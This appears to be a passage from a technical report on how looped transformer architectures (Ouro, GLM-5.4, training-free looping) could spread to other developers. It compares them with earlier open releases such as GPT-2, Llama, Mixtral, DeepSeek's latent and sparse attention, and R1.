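Ouro's developers published its weights, and in 2026 another team used them to reduce one of the main sources of extra computation in looped models. Ordinary attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, and a looped model repeats it on every pass. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which each new token updates. It is faster on long texts and needs no growing cache, but it is worse at retrieving exact details.

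Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, replaced 18 of the 24 attention layers in Ouro's 1.4B model with linear ones. The new model, the student, started with the original's token table, feed-forward networks and normalisation steps, so it mainly had to relearn attention. Its training had three stages:

1. Each linear layer learned to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaced. In this stage the team replaced all 24. (100 million tokens)
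2. The team put six of the original attention layers back and trained the student to match Ouro's next-token probabilities, first after every pass and later only after the last one. (600 million tokens)
3. The student continued with the same matching on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. (600 million tokens)

Training the student took 1.3 billion tokens in total, about a six-thousandth of Ouro's own training data. One H100 could complete this training in about two days, while training Ouro 1.4B took the equivalent of roughly 200,000 hours on one chip. Deng and colleagues report that the student largely kept the original's quality, although its mathematics depended heavily on the reasoning examples in the last stage. They measured the speed gain on similar models trained from scratch. With eight texts of about 8,000 tokens each, a looped model that mixed full and linear attention generated text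 about five times as fast as one with full attention only. This makes looping more attractive to companies that serve many users at once.

This route depends on having the weights more than the others do. The first stage needs the outputs of individual layers and the second needs predictions after every pass, but a paid interface would return only the final text and perhaps some probabilities. Rui-jie Zhu worked on both the released model and LT2, so LT2 isn't quite a case of outsiders building on a release. But it started from public files, and its code is public too.

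### Looping a model that already exists

A developer can also start with an ordinary model and add the loop. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.4, which it announced on 23 November 2026. It took the 78-layer GLM-5 base model and trained it further with layers 27 to 54 running twice. The first 26 layers and the last 24 still run once, so the effective depth is 26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106. Maier describes three changes Z.ai made to get this to work.

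At first, the second pass overwrote each token's state. The numbers in the state grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those they were trained on. Z.ai therefore added a gate, a small function that sets how much of the block's update is written into the state for each token and pass. A gate value of 0.3 would write 30% of the update. After training, the first pass wrote a small part of its update and the second wrote all of it. The first pass wrote more on harder tokens.

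The KV cache was another problem, since a second pass normally needs its own keys and values. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the entries selected by the first and keeps its own only for the latest 128 tokens. At the model's maximum of a million tokens, its own entries take up about 0.01% of a full second cache. Nanbeige's developers had rejected cache sharing because it reduced the gains from looping. Z.ai's compromise may avoid some of that loss by giving the second pass its own entries for nearby text, but the company's only controlled results compare looping with not looping, so they don't measure the effect of sharing.

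Z.ai also reduced the work of choosing which tokens to attend to. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which a small indexer selects a subset of earlier tokens for each new one. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the first pass's selections, which Z.ai found nearly as good as selecting again. This extends a technique from GLM-5.2, which, as Raschka explains, shares selections between layers. Z.ai estimates that sharing between layers cuts computation per token 2.9-fold at a million tokens, though memory use falls by less.

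To test the loop, Z.ai trained a looped and an unlooped version of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same design as the large one. The looped version used about 10% more training compute in total. With reasoning switched on, they scored (in %):

| Test | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
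| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The AIME scores would fit 46 and 73 correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of the 30 problems), so the difference probably isn't luck in a single run. An unlooped model also seems unlikely to improve this much from 10% more compute, but Z.ai didn't train one with the extra compute, and the low starting scores leave plenty of room for improvement. The looped version wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, which Z.ai takes as a sign that some reasoning had moved into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the extra training could also have shortened the answers.

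It is unknown whether the full-size model gains as much. Z.ai says it is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters but gives no benchmark scores. Xataka cites an independent coding test in which the full-size GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

GLM-5.4's weights weren't available when Maier wrote on 27 November. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), promises them after "necessary safety hardening". The company opened its paid API on 2 December, and IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* lists prices but no date for the weights.

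Competitors can try the method without waiting for a looped model, because they can convert an ordinary one using its weights and a description of the loop. Z.ai has explained which layers to repeat and how to handle the state, the cache and the indexer, and GLM-5 is free to download. Converting it would still take a lot of chips. A tenth of the compute for the first training stage of IFM's 32B model would be about 300,000 chip-hours, and GLM-5 is more than 20 times as large as that model. Converting a smaller model takes much less compute, and any open-weight transformer can be the starting point.

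### Rebuilding a design from its description

A configuration file may be enough for other developers to copy ordinary changes in a model's size or proportions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, read GLM-5's dimensions from its published file. It also confirmed that GLM-5.1 has the same dimensions, since the two models' files differ only in a field for a software version. A looped model's file would presumably also include which layers repeat and how often, but not how to train them.

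In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Ouro's 1.4B design and trained it from scratch on 310 billion tokens. This took about 3% of Ouro's compute, which is still roughly 8,000 chip-hours. The team wanted to use a single pretraining stage instead of the several that Ouro's developers had used. But early in training, the exit gate, which controls how many passes the model makes, learned to stop after the first pass. The later passes then received no training signal, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer.

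The loss looked normal throughout, so a team that watched only the loss would have finished an expensive run without noticing that its model wasn't looping. Marchenko and colleagues found the fault by tracking the exit probabilities. Ouro's developers had set the strength of their entropy term, which keeps these probabilities spread out, to 0.05 after their first stage. In a test run with that value and the full learning rate from the start, the gate collapsed and hadn't recovered when the run ended after 2,267 steps. Raising the strength to 0.15 and increasing the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps prevented the collapse.

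Their model scores below the original Ouro on most tests, as expected with so much less training. But the team trained ordinary models on the same data, which makes its results easier to interpret than Ouro's. With four passes, the looped model got 83.3% on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and 82.8% for one with 3.9 billion. On HellaSwag, the everyday common-sense test, it got 59.3%, close to the small ordinary model's 57.3% and well below the large one's 67.9%. The looped model also cost 1.4 times as much to train as the large ordinary model, so it is mainly useful when memory is limited.

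A report also lets researchers combine a technique with ideas from elsewhere. *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) combines looping with hyper-connections, which other researchers had published. Hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of each token's state (four in this case) and learn how much to read from each copy, how much to write to it and how much of it to keep. The earlier version does this around every attention and feed-forward step. *Hyperloop Transformers* does it only after each pass through the loop, which adds about 300,000 parameters to a model of 990 million.

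That model reached a perplexity of 8.49, where lower is better. A plain looped model of the same size reached 8.68, and an ordinary transformer with the same effective depth and twice the parameters reached 8.60. The improvement may not last through longer training. When the researchers trained their smallest models on eight times as much text, the ordinary transformer did slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.15 compared with 12.19.

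Building Hyperloop did not require the weights of any looped model. The researchers used public training data and mostly standard settings. At the speed they measured, eight H100s would train the 990-million-parameter model in about six and a half days. They did lack a fast software routine for the original form of hyper-connections, which its developers had described but not released. A straightforward implementation of the original method cut training speed by about 40%, while the researchers' own version barely slowed it.

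### What software support saves

In October 2026, Vilnius-based Digisensus set out to repeat some middle layers in two ordinary Alibaba models, Qwen3.8-27B and the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without training them. It had to write its own software for looping because vLLM, the standard program it used, assumed that each layer runs once. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* explains that most layers in these models keep a running memory, which they update as they process text. If such a layer runs three times, it updates its memory three times. The modified program therefore had to save the memory before the loop and restore it before each extra pass.

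Before measuring anything on Flash-Next, Digisensus ran the extra passes and threw away their results, which should have left the answers unchanged. Only 13 of 40 answers stayed the same. A counter had stuck after the loop, so all later layers ran as if on a repeat pass and stopped writing to memory. Without this check, Digisensus would have tested a broken program and concluded that looping does serious harm.

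Once vLLM supports a released looped model, most later users don't have to add that support themselves, but the support doesn't carry over to every design. For example, GLM-5.4's partly shared cache will probably need its own code, even in programs that already run Inkling 2 Mini.

### How far individuals can go

Digisensus was testing a method that makes looping almost free. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeat a block of middle layers in a finished model and leave its weights alone. Simply running the block again usually made the model worse, so they took smaller steps. If g(x) is the block's output for a state x, each of K passes computes

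x ← x + (1/K) × (g(x) − x).

With K = 2, the state moves halfway towards the block's output. The block then runs again from the new state, which moves halfway towards the new output. Chen and colleagues compare this to following a curve. An ordinary layer takes one long straight step, while several short steps, with the direction recalculated before each, should stay closer to the curve. The model therefore makes much the same revision in smaller steps, and doesn't become deeper in the way GLM-5.4 does.

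The reported gains are small: 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro for a 4B model, 1.14 on CommonsenseQA for a 30B model, and 1.20 on OpenBookQA for a 16B model. Each headline figure comes from a different test, so it is hard to tell how consistent the benefit is.

Digisensus found no reliable gain from repeating layers. On Qwen3.8-27B, two identical runs over the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro differed on 233 answers, and no choice of layers or number of passes improved the score by more than this kind of variation between runs. Repeating the first four layers cut accuracy on a smaller set of questions from 61% to 11%. On Flash-Next, the best of 34 settings gained 0.7 points on 1,000 questions, but the two most promising settings showed no reliable improvement on 2,000 new ones. Small steps did less damage than plain repetition, as Chen and colleagues had found.

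This careful work shows that a useful gain on knowledge tests is unlikely at these sizes. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Digisensus turned off the models' reasoning mode and scored the first token of the reply, while trained looped models gain most on problems with several steps. But the 4B model's improvement was also on MMLU-Pro, so the choice of test can't fully explain the results.

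Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, got more encouraging results with a little training. He froze all the weights of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, looped its 16 middle layers and trained only small connecting parts that carry information between passes. These parts take up 22.8 MB, less than a thousandth of the model's size. On 4 December 2026 he published them with the training code and instructions for running the looped model on a Mac or a single H100. With three passes, the looped model solved 585 of 681 problems, compared with 561 for the original. The table shows the number solved on each test.

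| Test | Problems | Original | Control | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 60 | 29 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 33 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 120 | 108 | 108 | 109 | 112 |
| Agentic State Planner | 80 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 79 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 127 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
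| HumanEvalFix | 164 | 161 | 157 | 162 | 161 |
| Total | 681 | 561 | 561 | 565 | 585 |

Eleven of the 24 extra solutions come from one set of 60 programming problems. On that set, the looped model solved 14 problems that the original model missed, and missed three that the original solved. If looping made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. But Titus ran eight tests, and the chance that at least one would give a result this strong by luck is about 10%. He also tried several versions of the loop, which raises that chance further. The gains on the two AIME sets total three problems.

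The control, labelled "d=1", presumably has the new parts installed but makes no extra pass. It ties with the original overall, which is good evidence that installing these parts doesn't raise the total. But on individual tests it differs from the original by up to five problems in either direction, and on half the tests it does at least as well as the model with three passes. So changes of one or two problems can't support Titus's count of seven wins, a tie and no regressions.

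His scoring may also favour the looped model. On the coding and maths tests, it seems to count only answers that finish within 28,672 tokens, so a model that writes less would hit the limit less often. The looped model used 14% fewer tokens on AIME 2025. Shorter answers would still be a practical benefit, but a different one from better reasoning. A few repeated runs on several hundred new programming problems would settle most of these doubts at little cost.

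Even if the gain disappears, Titus has shown that an individual can build and distribute a working looped version of a strong open-weight model that ordinary hardware can run. He needed an ordinary model's weights, some training and a lot of engineering skill.

### Training from scratch or converting

Developers can also learn from a release without using any of its files. Marchenko and colleagues credit Ouro with showing that looped models can be trained at scale. Z.ai reports that it tested looping at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters, which gives other large companies a reason to try it. Accounts of what failed are also useful, because they help other developers avoid repeating the same experiments.

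Developers' accounts can differ on whether to train a model from scratch or convert an existing one. Z.ai preferred conversion. Nanbeige's developers, at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, preferred training from scratch, though *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) gives no figures for the comparison.

Nanbeige's developers compared one looped model with another, while Z.ai compared looped models with ordinary ones that had the same training budget. A looped model trained from scratch could beat a converted one and still lose to an ordinary model.

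In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both comparisons with small models of about 370 million parameters. A looped model trained from scratch and one converted from an ordinary model both reached a loss of 2.76 on the same amount of text. This doesn't reproduce the clear advantage that Nanbeige's developers found for training from scratch. The converted model also used about 7% less compute, because it ran without the loop for part of its training. An ordinary model with a separate layer for each layer application in the looped models reached a slightly better loss of 2.74, using the same compute as the looped model trained from scratch. That result fits Z.ai's experience, although the ordinary model had 18% more parameters.

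Part of that advantage may come from which layers repeat. Nanbeige's model runs its whole stack twice, so a model converted to that design feeds the output of its last layer, which is shaped for predicting the next token, into a first layer trained to take a fresh token. GLM-5.4 repeats only middle layers, whose inputs and outputs are probably more alike. Marchenko and colleagues ran into the mismatch between last and first layers when they looped all of Qwen3-1.7B. Without a correction, the second and third passes predicted worse than the first. When they mixed the original token back in before each later pass, in a proportion set by a single learned number, the later passes predicted better than the first.

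That conversion took less than 1% of the compute used to train Qwen3-1.7B originally, or under about 3,000 chip-hours. With one of two training data mixtures, the converted model scored clearly higher on two maths tests and MMLU-Pro than the original model trained further on the same data. An ordinary 4B model with a similar running cost was still stronger. How Nanbeige's developers converted their test model, and how long they trained it afterwards, could therefore have made a large difference.

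A converted model can also lose some of its old ability. Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *One Model, Two Paths* that training only the looped output made the model worse when it ran without the loop. Training both outputs together avoided most of this loss, and the looped model still outperformed one that had simply trained for longer.

The best time to add the loop may be partway through training. Liang and colleagues started with a shallow model, deepened it by copying layers, and switched on the loop after 44% of the training text. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model averaged 27.52 on 22 tests, compared with 22.99 for an ordinary model with the same text, compute and number of parameters.

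Whether to convert an existing model or train one with the loop from the start also depends on what a developer already has. Z.ai had already paid to train GLM-5, so it only had to consider the extra cost of the loop. Boss Zhipin was training a new model, and including the loop from the start spared it a separate conversion. That model was trained on 28 trillion tokens, which took roughly 750,000 chip-hours with two passes. Few organisations can afford a training run of that size, but many more could convert a small open-weight model, and there are plenty without loops to choose from.

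## What spread from earlier open releases

GPT-2 and Llama mostly gave people a capability they lacked, while competitors built DeepSeek's attention designs into their own models. DeepSeek's designs are the closer parallel to looping, but GPT-2 and Llama are also relevant because Inkling 2 Mini is itself a useful model.

| Release | What was new | What the developer published | Early uses by others | What mainly spread |
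|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Size and fluency | Paper and smallest model; full weights after nine months | More than five replications in six months | Capability |
| Llama, February 2023 | Strong small models | Paper; weights for approved researchers, until a leak | Laptop software and fine-tuned models within weeks | Capability |
| Mixtral, December 2023 | A strong open mixture of experts | Weights under Apache 2.0 | Many open mixtures of experts from 2024 | Both |
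| Mamba, December 2023 | Layers with a fixed-size memory | Paper, code, small models | Hybrid models from 2024 | A component |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Latent attention | Report and weights | Conversion methods after nine months | Technique |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | A simple way to train reasoning | Report and weights | Small replications within days | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Sparse attention with a trained indexer | Report, weights and inference code | GLM-5 after five months | Technique |

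### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had scaled up its previous model, using more than ten times the parameters and training data, so other developers learned little from its architecture. But GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, which worried the company. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists dangers including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam.

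OpenAI published a paper, some code for generating text and only the smallest model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to leave time for discussion.

The company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between these releases, outside partners studied the models that the public couldn't yet download. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

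By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version (*OpenGPT-2*). Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

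The students started from the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI hadn't explained exactly how it cleaned its data, so they collected web pages linked from Reddit and chose their own filters. Their model still reached perplexities similar to those of OpenAI's model on most datasets. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt that year, describes how the replicator had to solve problems with poorly documented software for Google's AI chips by trial and error.

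Holding back the weights therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by roughly half a year, but did little to stop organisations that could train their own.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documented cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the previous size. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

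The lack of observed misuse is only partly reassuring, because someone who used GPT-2 carefully could have escaped notice. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, an accuracy the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

Small looped models are at least as easy to rebuild as GPT-2 was. Marchenko and colleagues' version of Ouro would cost about $16,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But GPT-2's replicators matched the model OpenAI was withholding, while a small research model isn't a substitute for a large product.

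### Llama's leak

Meta's first Llama models had 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their architecture combined parts from earlier models, and they attracted interest mainly because the smaller ones performed well after training on unusually large amounts of text. Meta published a paper but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence.

About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes an earlier failure of this kind. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version as the first stage of a gradual release.

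In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run Llama on a MacBook. That month a Stanford group introduced Alpaca, a 7B Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The group generated the examples with an OpenAI model and spent less than $600 on the whole project. Others fine-tuned Llama on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and some made "uncensored" versions by removing refusals from the training examples.

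Universities could get the LLaMA weights from Meta, so Alpaca probably didn't depend on the leak. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and companies, though only for a few months. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The harm is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what people run on their own machines.

Software built for earlier open models stayed in use after newer models replaced them. llama.cpp is still one of the main programs for running models at home, and Unsloth's instructions for Inkling 2 Mini cover it. Llama's combination of components also became a common starting point for other developers, although Meta didn't invent the components. A popular looped model could also lead to software that stays in use, even if better ones soon replace the model.

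### Mixtral and later mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts were already familiar from research when the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8×7B. Google had described GShard, which had more than 600 billion parameters, in 2020. With Mixtral, people could download a good model of this kind and use it commercially, and Mistral AI contributed code so that vLLM could run it.

Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token, activating 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the reference point for open models with a few large experts. Later designs in the survey have many more experts per layer and use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 routed experts per layer and activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.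 Kimi K2, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses eight of 384 and activates 32.6 billion of about a trillion.

A router that picks two of eight experts can choose among 28 combinations, while one that picks eight of 256 can in principle choose among about 400 trillion, which allows the experts to specialise much more.

Mistral AI, which had made open mixtures of experts popular, later built on a competitor's version. Its Large 3 model adopted DeepSeek-V3's architecture, with somewhat larger experts, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Mistral AI describes Large 3 as a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. It was the company's first mixture of experts since the Mixtral series, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*.

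Looping was in a similar position before Inkling 2 Mini, with several research models but no widely used product. If Mixtral is a guide, other developers may take up looping but reject Inkling 2 Mini's arrangement of layers. The incentives differ, however, because looping mainly saves memory, while a mixture of experts saves computation, which attracts companies with large servers.

### Latent attention

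DeepSeek, another Chinese company, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in DeepSeek-V2. MLA caches one short list of numbers per token in each layer, instead of separate keys and values for every attention head. Each head can derive its keys and values from this list.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps for a model with 128 heads:

1. The layer multiplies the token's state h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix D. The result, c = D × h, has 512 numbers.
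2. Each head i has two further matrices, U(i) and V(i). It obtains its key as U(i) × c and its value as V(i) × c.
3. The layer computes a separate key of 64 numbers from h to carry the token's position. All heads share it.

The cache holds only c and the position key, which together take up 576 numbers. The program doesn't have to rebuild the full keys. *MLAfication* (2026), which describes a method for giving existing models this kind of attention, gives the algebra. If q is a head's query, then q · (U × c) = (Uᵀ × q) · c, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The program can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with every cached c. The position key stays separate because it changes with each token's place in the text, so the program couldn't fold it into one fixed matrix.

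DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, its cache compares with two alternatives for the same layers as follows:

| Design | Numbers per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own keys and values for all 128 heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |
| Eight shared sets of keys and values | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 250 KB | 33 GB |
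| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

MLA's cache is about 3.6 times smaller than that of grouped-query attention, the design in the second row, where several heads share a set of keys and values. This is a fairer comparison than the 57-fold reduction from the first design, because most large models already used grouped-query attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences between actual models, with 328 KB per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. The differences are larger partly because those two models have more layers than DeepSeek-V3.

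Several developers used MLA in their largest models. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that Moonshot AI openly based Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on DeepSeek's architecture. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter Korean model that also uses MLA. Its team had about four months and a fixed computing budget, so it had good reason to prefer a design that others had already tested at scale. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the attention design of A.X K1's 688-billion-parameter successor.

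Adopting MLA wasn't always simple, even with DeepSeek's weights and reports available. When Z.ai tried it for *GLM-5*, it performed worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 48.9 rather than 53.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 33.5 rather than 38.5 on HumanEval, a programming test.

The problem arose in combination with Muon, the optimiser Z.ai used to turn gradients into weight updates. Muon rebalances each update across a whole matrix, and Z.ai's original recipe treated all the heads' matrices as one. When Z.ai applied Muon to each head's matrix separately, the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. The company considers this a match for grouped-query attention, although both scores remained slightly lower.

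Z.ai also found that DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads to suit a particular Nvidia chip, so Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. This reduced the computation needed to generate text without changing the amount needed for training.

Moonshot AI had also found that raw attention scores grew too large during training with Muon. Its remedy, MuonClip, scales the weights down when this happens. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model with its own form of MLA, adopts MuonClip's clipping step and adapts it to groups of heads that share keys. DeepSeek's release therefore led others to do further research, and some published what they learned.

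Developers could also add MLA to models they already had. By February 2025, two groups had published methods for doing this, both cited in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025). But MLA has not replaced the alternatives. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 65 models with grouped-query attention or a close relative among the 101 in his catalogue. Grouped-query attention is simpler, and the extra memory it uses may not matter much for a smaller model.

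MLA and looping are similar engineering choices. Both use some extra computation to save memory, both need new inference code, and developers can add either to a finished model. Unlike looping, MLA doesn't give the model more steps of hidden reasoning, so its history is useful for predicting whether developers will adopt looping, but we can learn little from it about oversight.

### Sparse attention and GLM-5

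MLA shrinks each entry in the cache, but each new token still has to be compared with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, reduces that work. It is the source of GLM-5's indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to read. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = sum over indexer heads j of w(j) × max(0, q(j) · k(s)).

Here q(j) is the indexer's query for head j, k(s) is the indexer's key for the earlier token s, and w(j) is a weight that depends on the current token. With two heads weighted 0.6 and 0.4, an earlier token with matches of 2 and −1 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, because negative matches count as 0. Another token with matches of 0.5 and 3 scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5, so the indexer ranks it higher.

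DeepSeek-V3.2 selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention step reads one cache entry in 64. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it has few heads and uses lower-precision numbers. The cache doesn't shrink, because the model may select any entry for a later token.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained the indexer to imitate the full attention pattern, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on the selection and trained the model and indexer together on another 943.7 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as the previous one. DeepSeek also published its inference code, which it said was meant to settle any ambiguity in the report's description.

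Z.ai published GLM-5 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in February 2026, five months after DeepSeek's first experimental release of the technique. Z.ai followed DeepSeek's two training stages but used only 20 billion tokens in the second, about 2% of DeepSeek's amount. After conversion to DSA, the base model's score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one long-text question-answering test but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another, which requires combining facts from several passages. After identical fine-tuning, the converted and original versions tied.

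Before settling on DSA, Z.ai tried alternatives on a 9-billion-parameter model. The crudest limited every second layer to the latest 4,096 tokens. Even after further training, the model's score on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, dropped from 75.3 to 44.9 at 128,000 tokens. Choosing more carefully which layers to restrict raised the score to 69.6. In a test on a different small model, DSA lost only 0.35 points at that length.

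Z.ai's description of DSA as "lossless by construction" is too strong. The indexer can miss a relevant token, and the comparison used different models for DSA and the alternatives. Still, the tests show that Z.ai examined the technique instead of simply copying it.

Other groups have used the indexer in different settings. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) reports training indexers for four frozen Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, without MLA. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes another developer's version and cites DeepSeek's reports. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has an indexer that works much like DeepSeek's but selects blocks of tokens.

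DeepSeek was already replacing MLA when other developers adopted it in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from September in which some layers reuse both the cached entries and the selections of earlier layers. The model stores most of the cache at four bits per number. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of DeepSeek-V3's.

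DSA is probably the closest precedent for looping. It was a frontier-adjacent technique that DeepSeek added to a finished model through further training, and a competitor, Z.ai, had it in a flagship model within months. Z.ai later added the loop to GLM-5.4. Because Z.ai is willing to try other developers' designs, it is a poor guide to how quickly a typical developer would act.

### R1 and reinforcement learning for reasoning

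In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that could solve much harder problems because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI hid the full reasoning text and didn't publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 report explained how to get similar results, and DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that let others train on the model's output.

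The method used simple rules to reward the model. A program checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, or ran tests on the solution to a programming problem. DeepSeek had described such rule-based rewards a month earlier in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, along with its use of an internal R1 model to produce training examples.

The training algorithm, GRPO, was also already public. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s version, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Using the group's average avoids the need for a second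 large model to estimate what reward to expect.

The R1 report's new finding was how well this worked. One version, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3's base model and received no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

Within days, a group at Berkeley published TinyZero, a small replication that cost under $30. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to check and revise its attempts. This showed that the basic effect was easy to reproduce on a narrow task.

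In a larger replication, *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that at first scored only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model trained from the same base. After several changes to the algorithm, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

DeepSeek's report had evidently left out some useful details, one of which became public much later. In a mixture-of-experts model, the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them can select different experts for the same token, which makes training unstable. DeepSeek began forcing both programs to use the same experts in March 2025, but didn't describe this until its V3.2 report that December, where it called the step "crucial".

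Some of the replications may also look more successful than they were. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that a Qwen maths model gained 21 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards, and 29 points with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many replications used Qwen models, so part of their improvement probably came from abilities the models already had.

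DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. These models learned to reason at length without reinforcement learning. A looped architecture can't spread this way, because another model that learns from a looped model's answers will still run its layers only once.

### The slow spread of linear layers

Open releases don't always lead to quick adoption. Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, replaced attention with state-space layers, which keep a fixed-size memory much as linear attention does. Its code and weights were public from the start, but three years later the largest open models still contain attention layers.

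Both kinds of layer lose exact details of long texts, so developers have mixed them with ordinary attention layers. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) traces such hybrids from H3 in 2023 through Jamba, which combines state-space layers with attention, to Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear in 2025.

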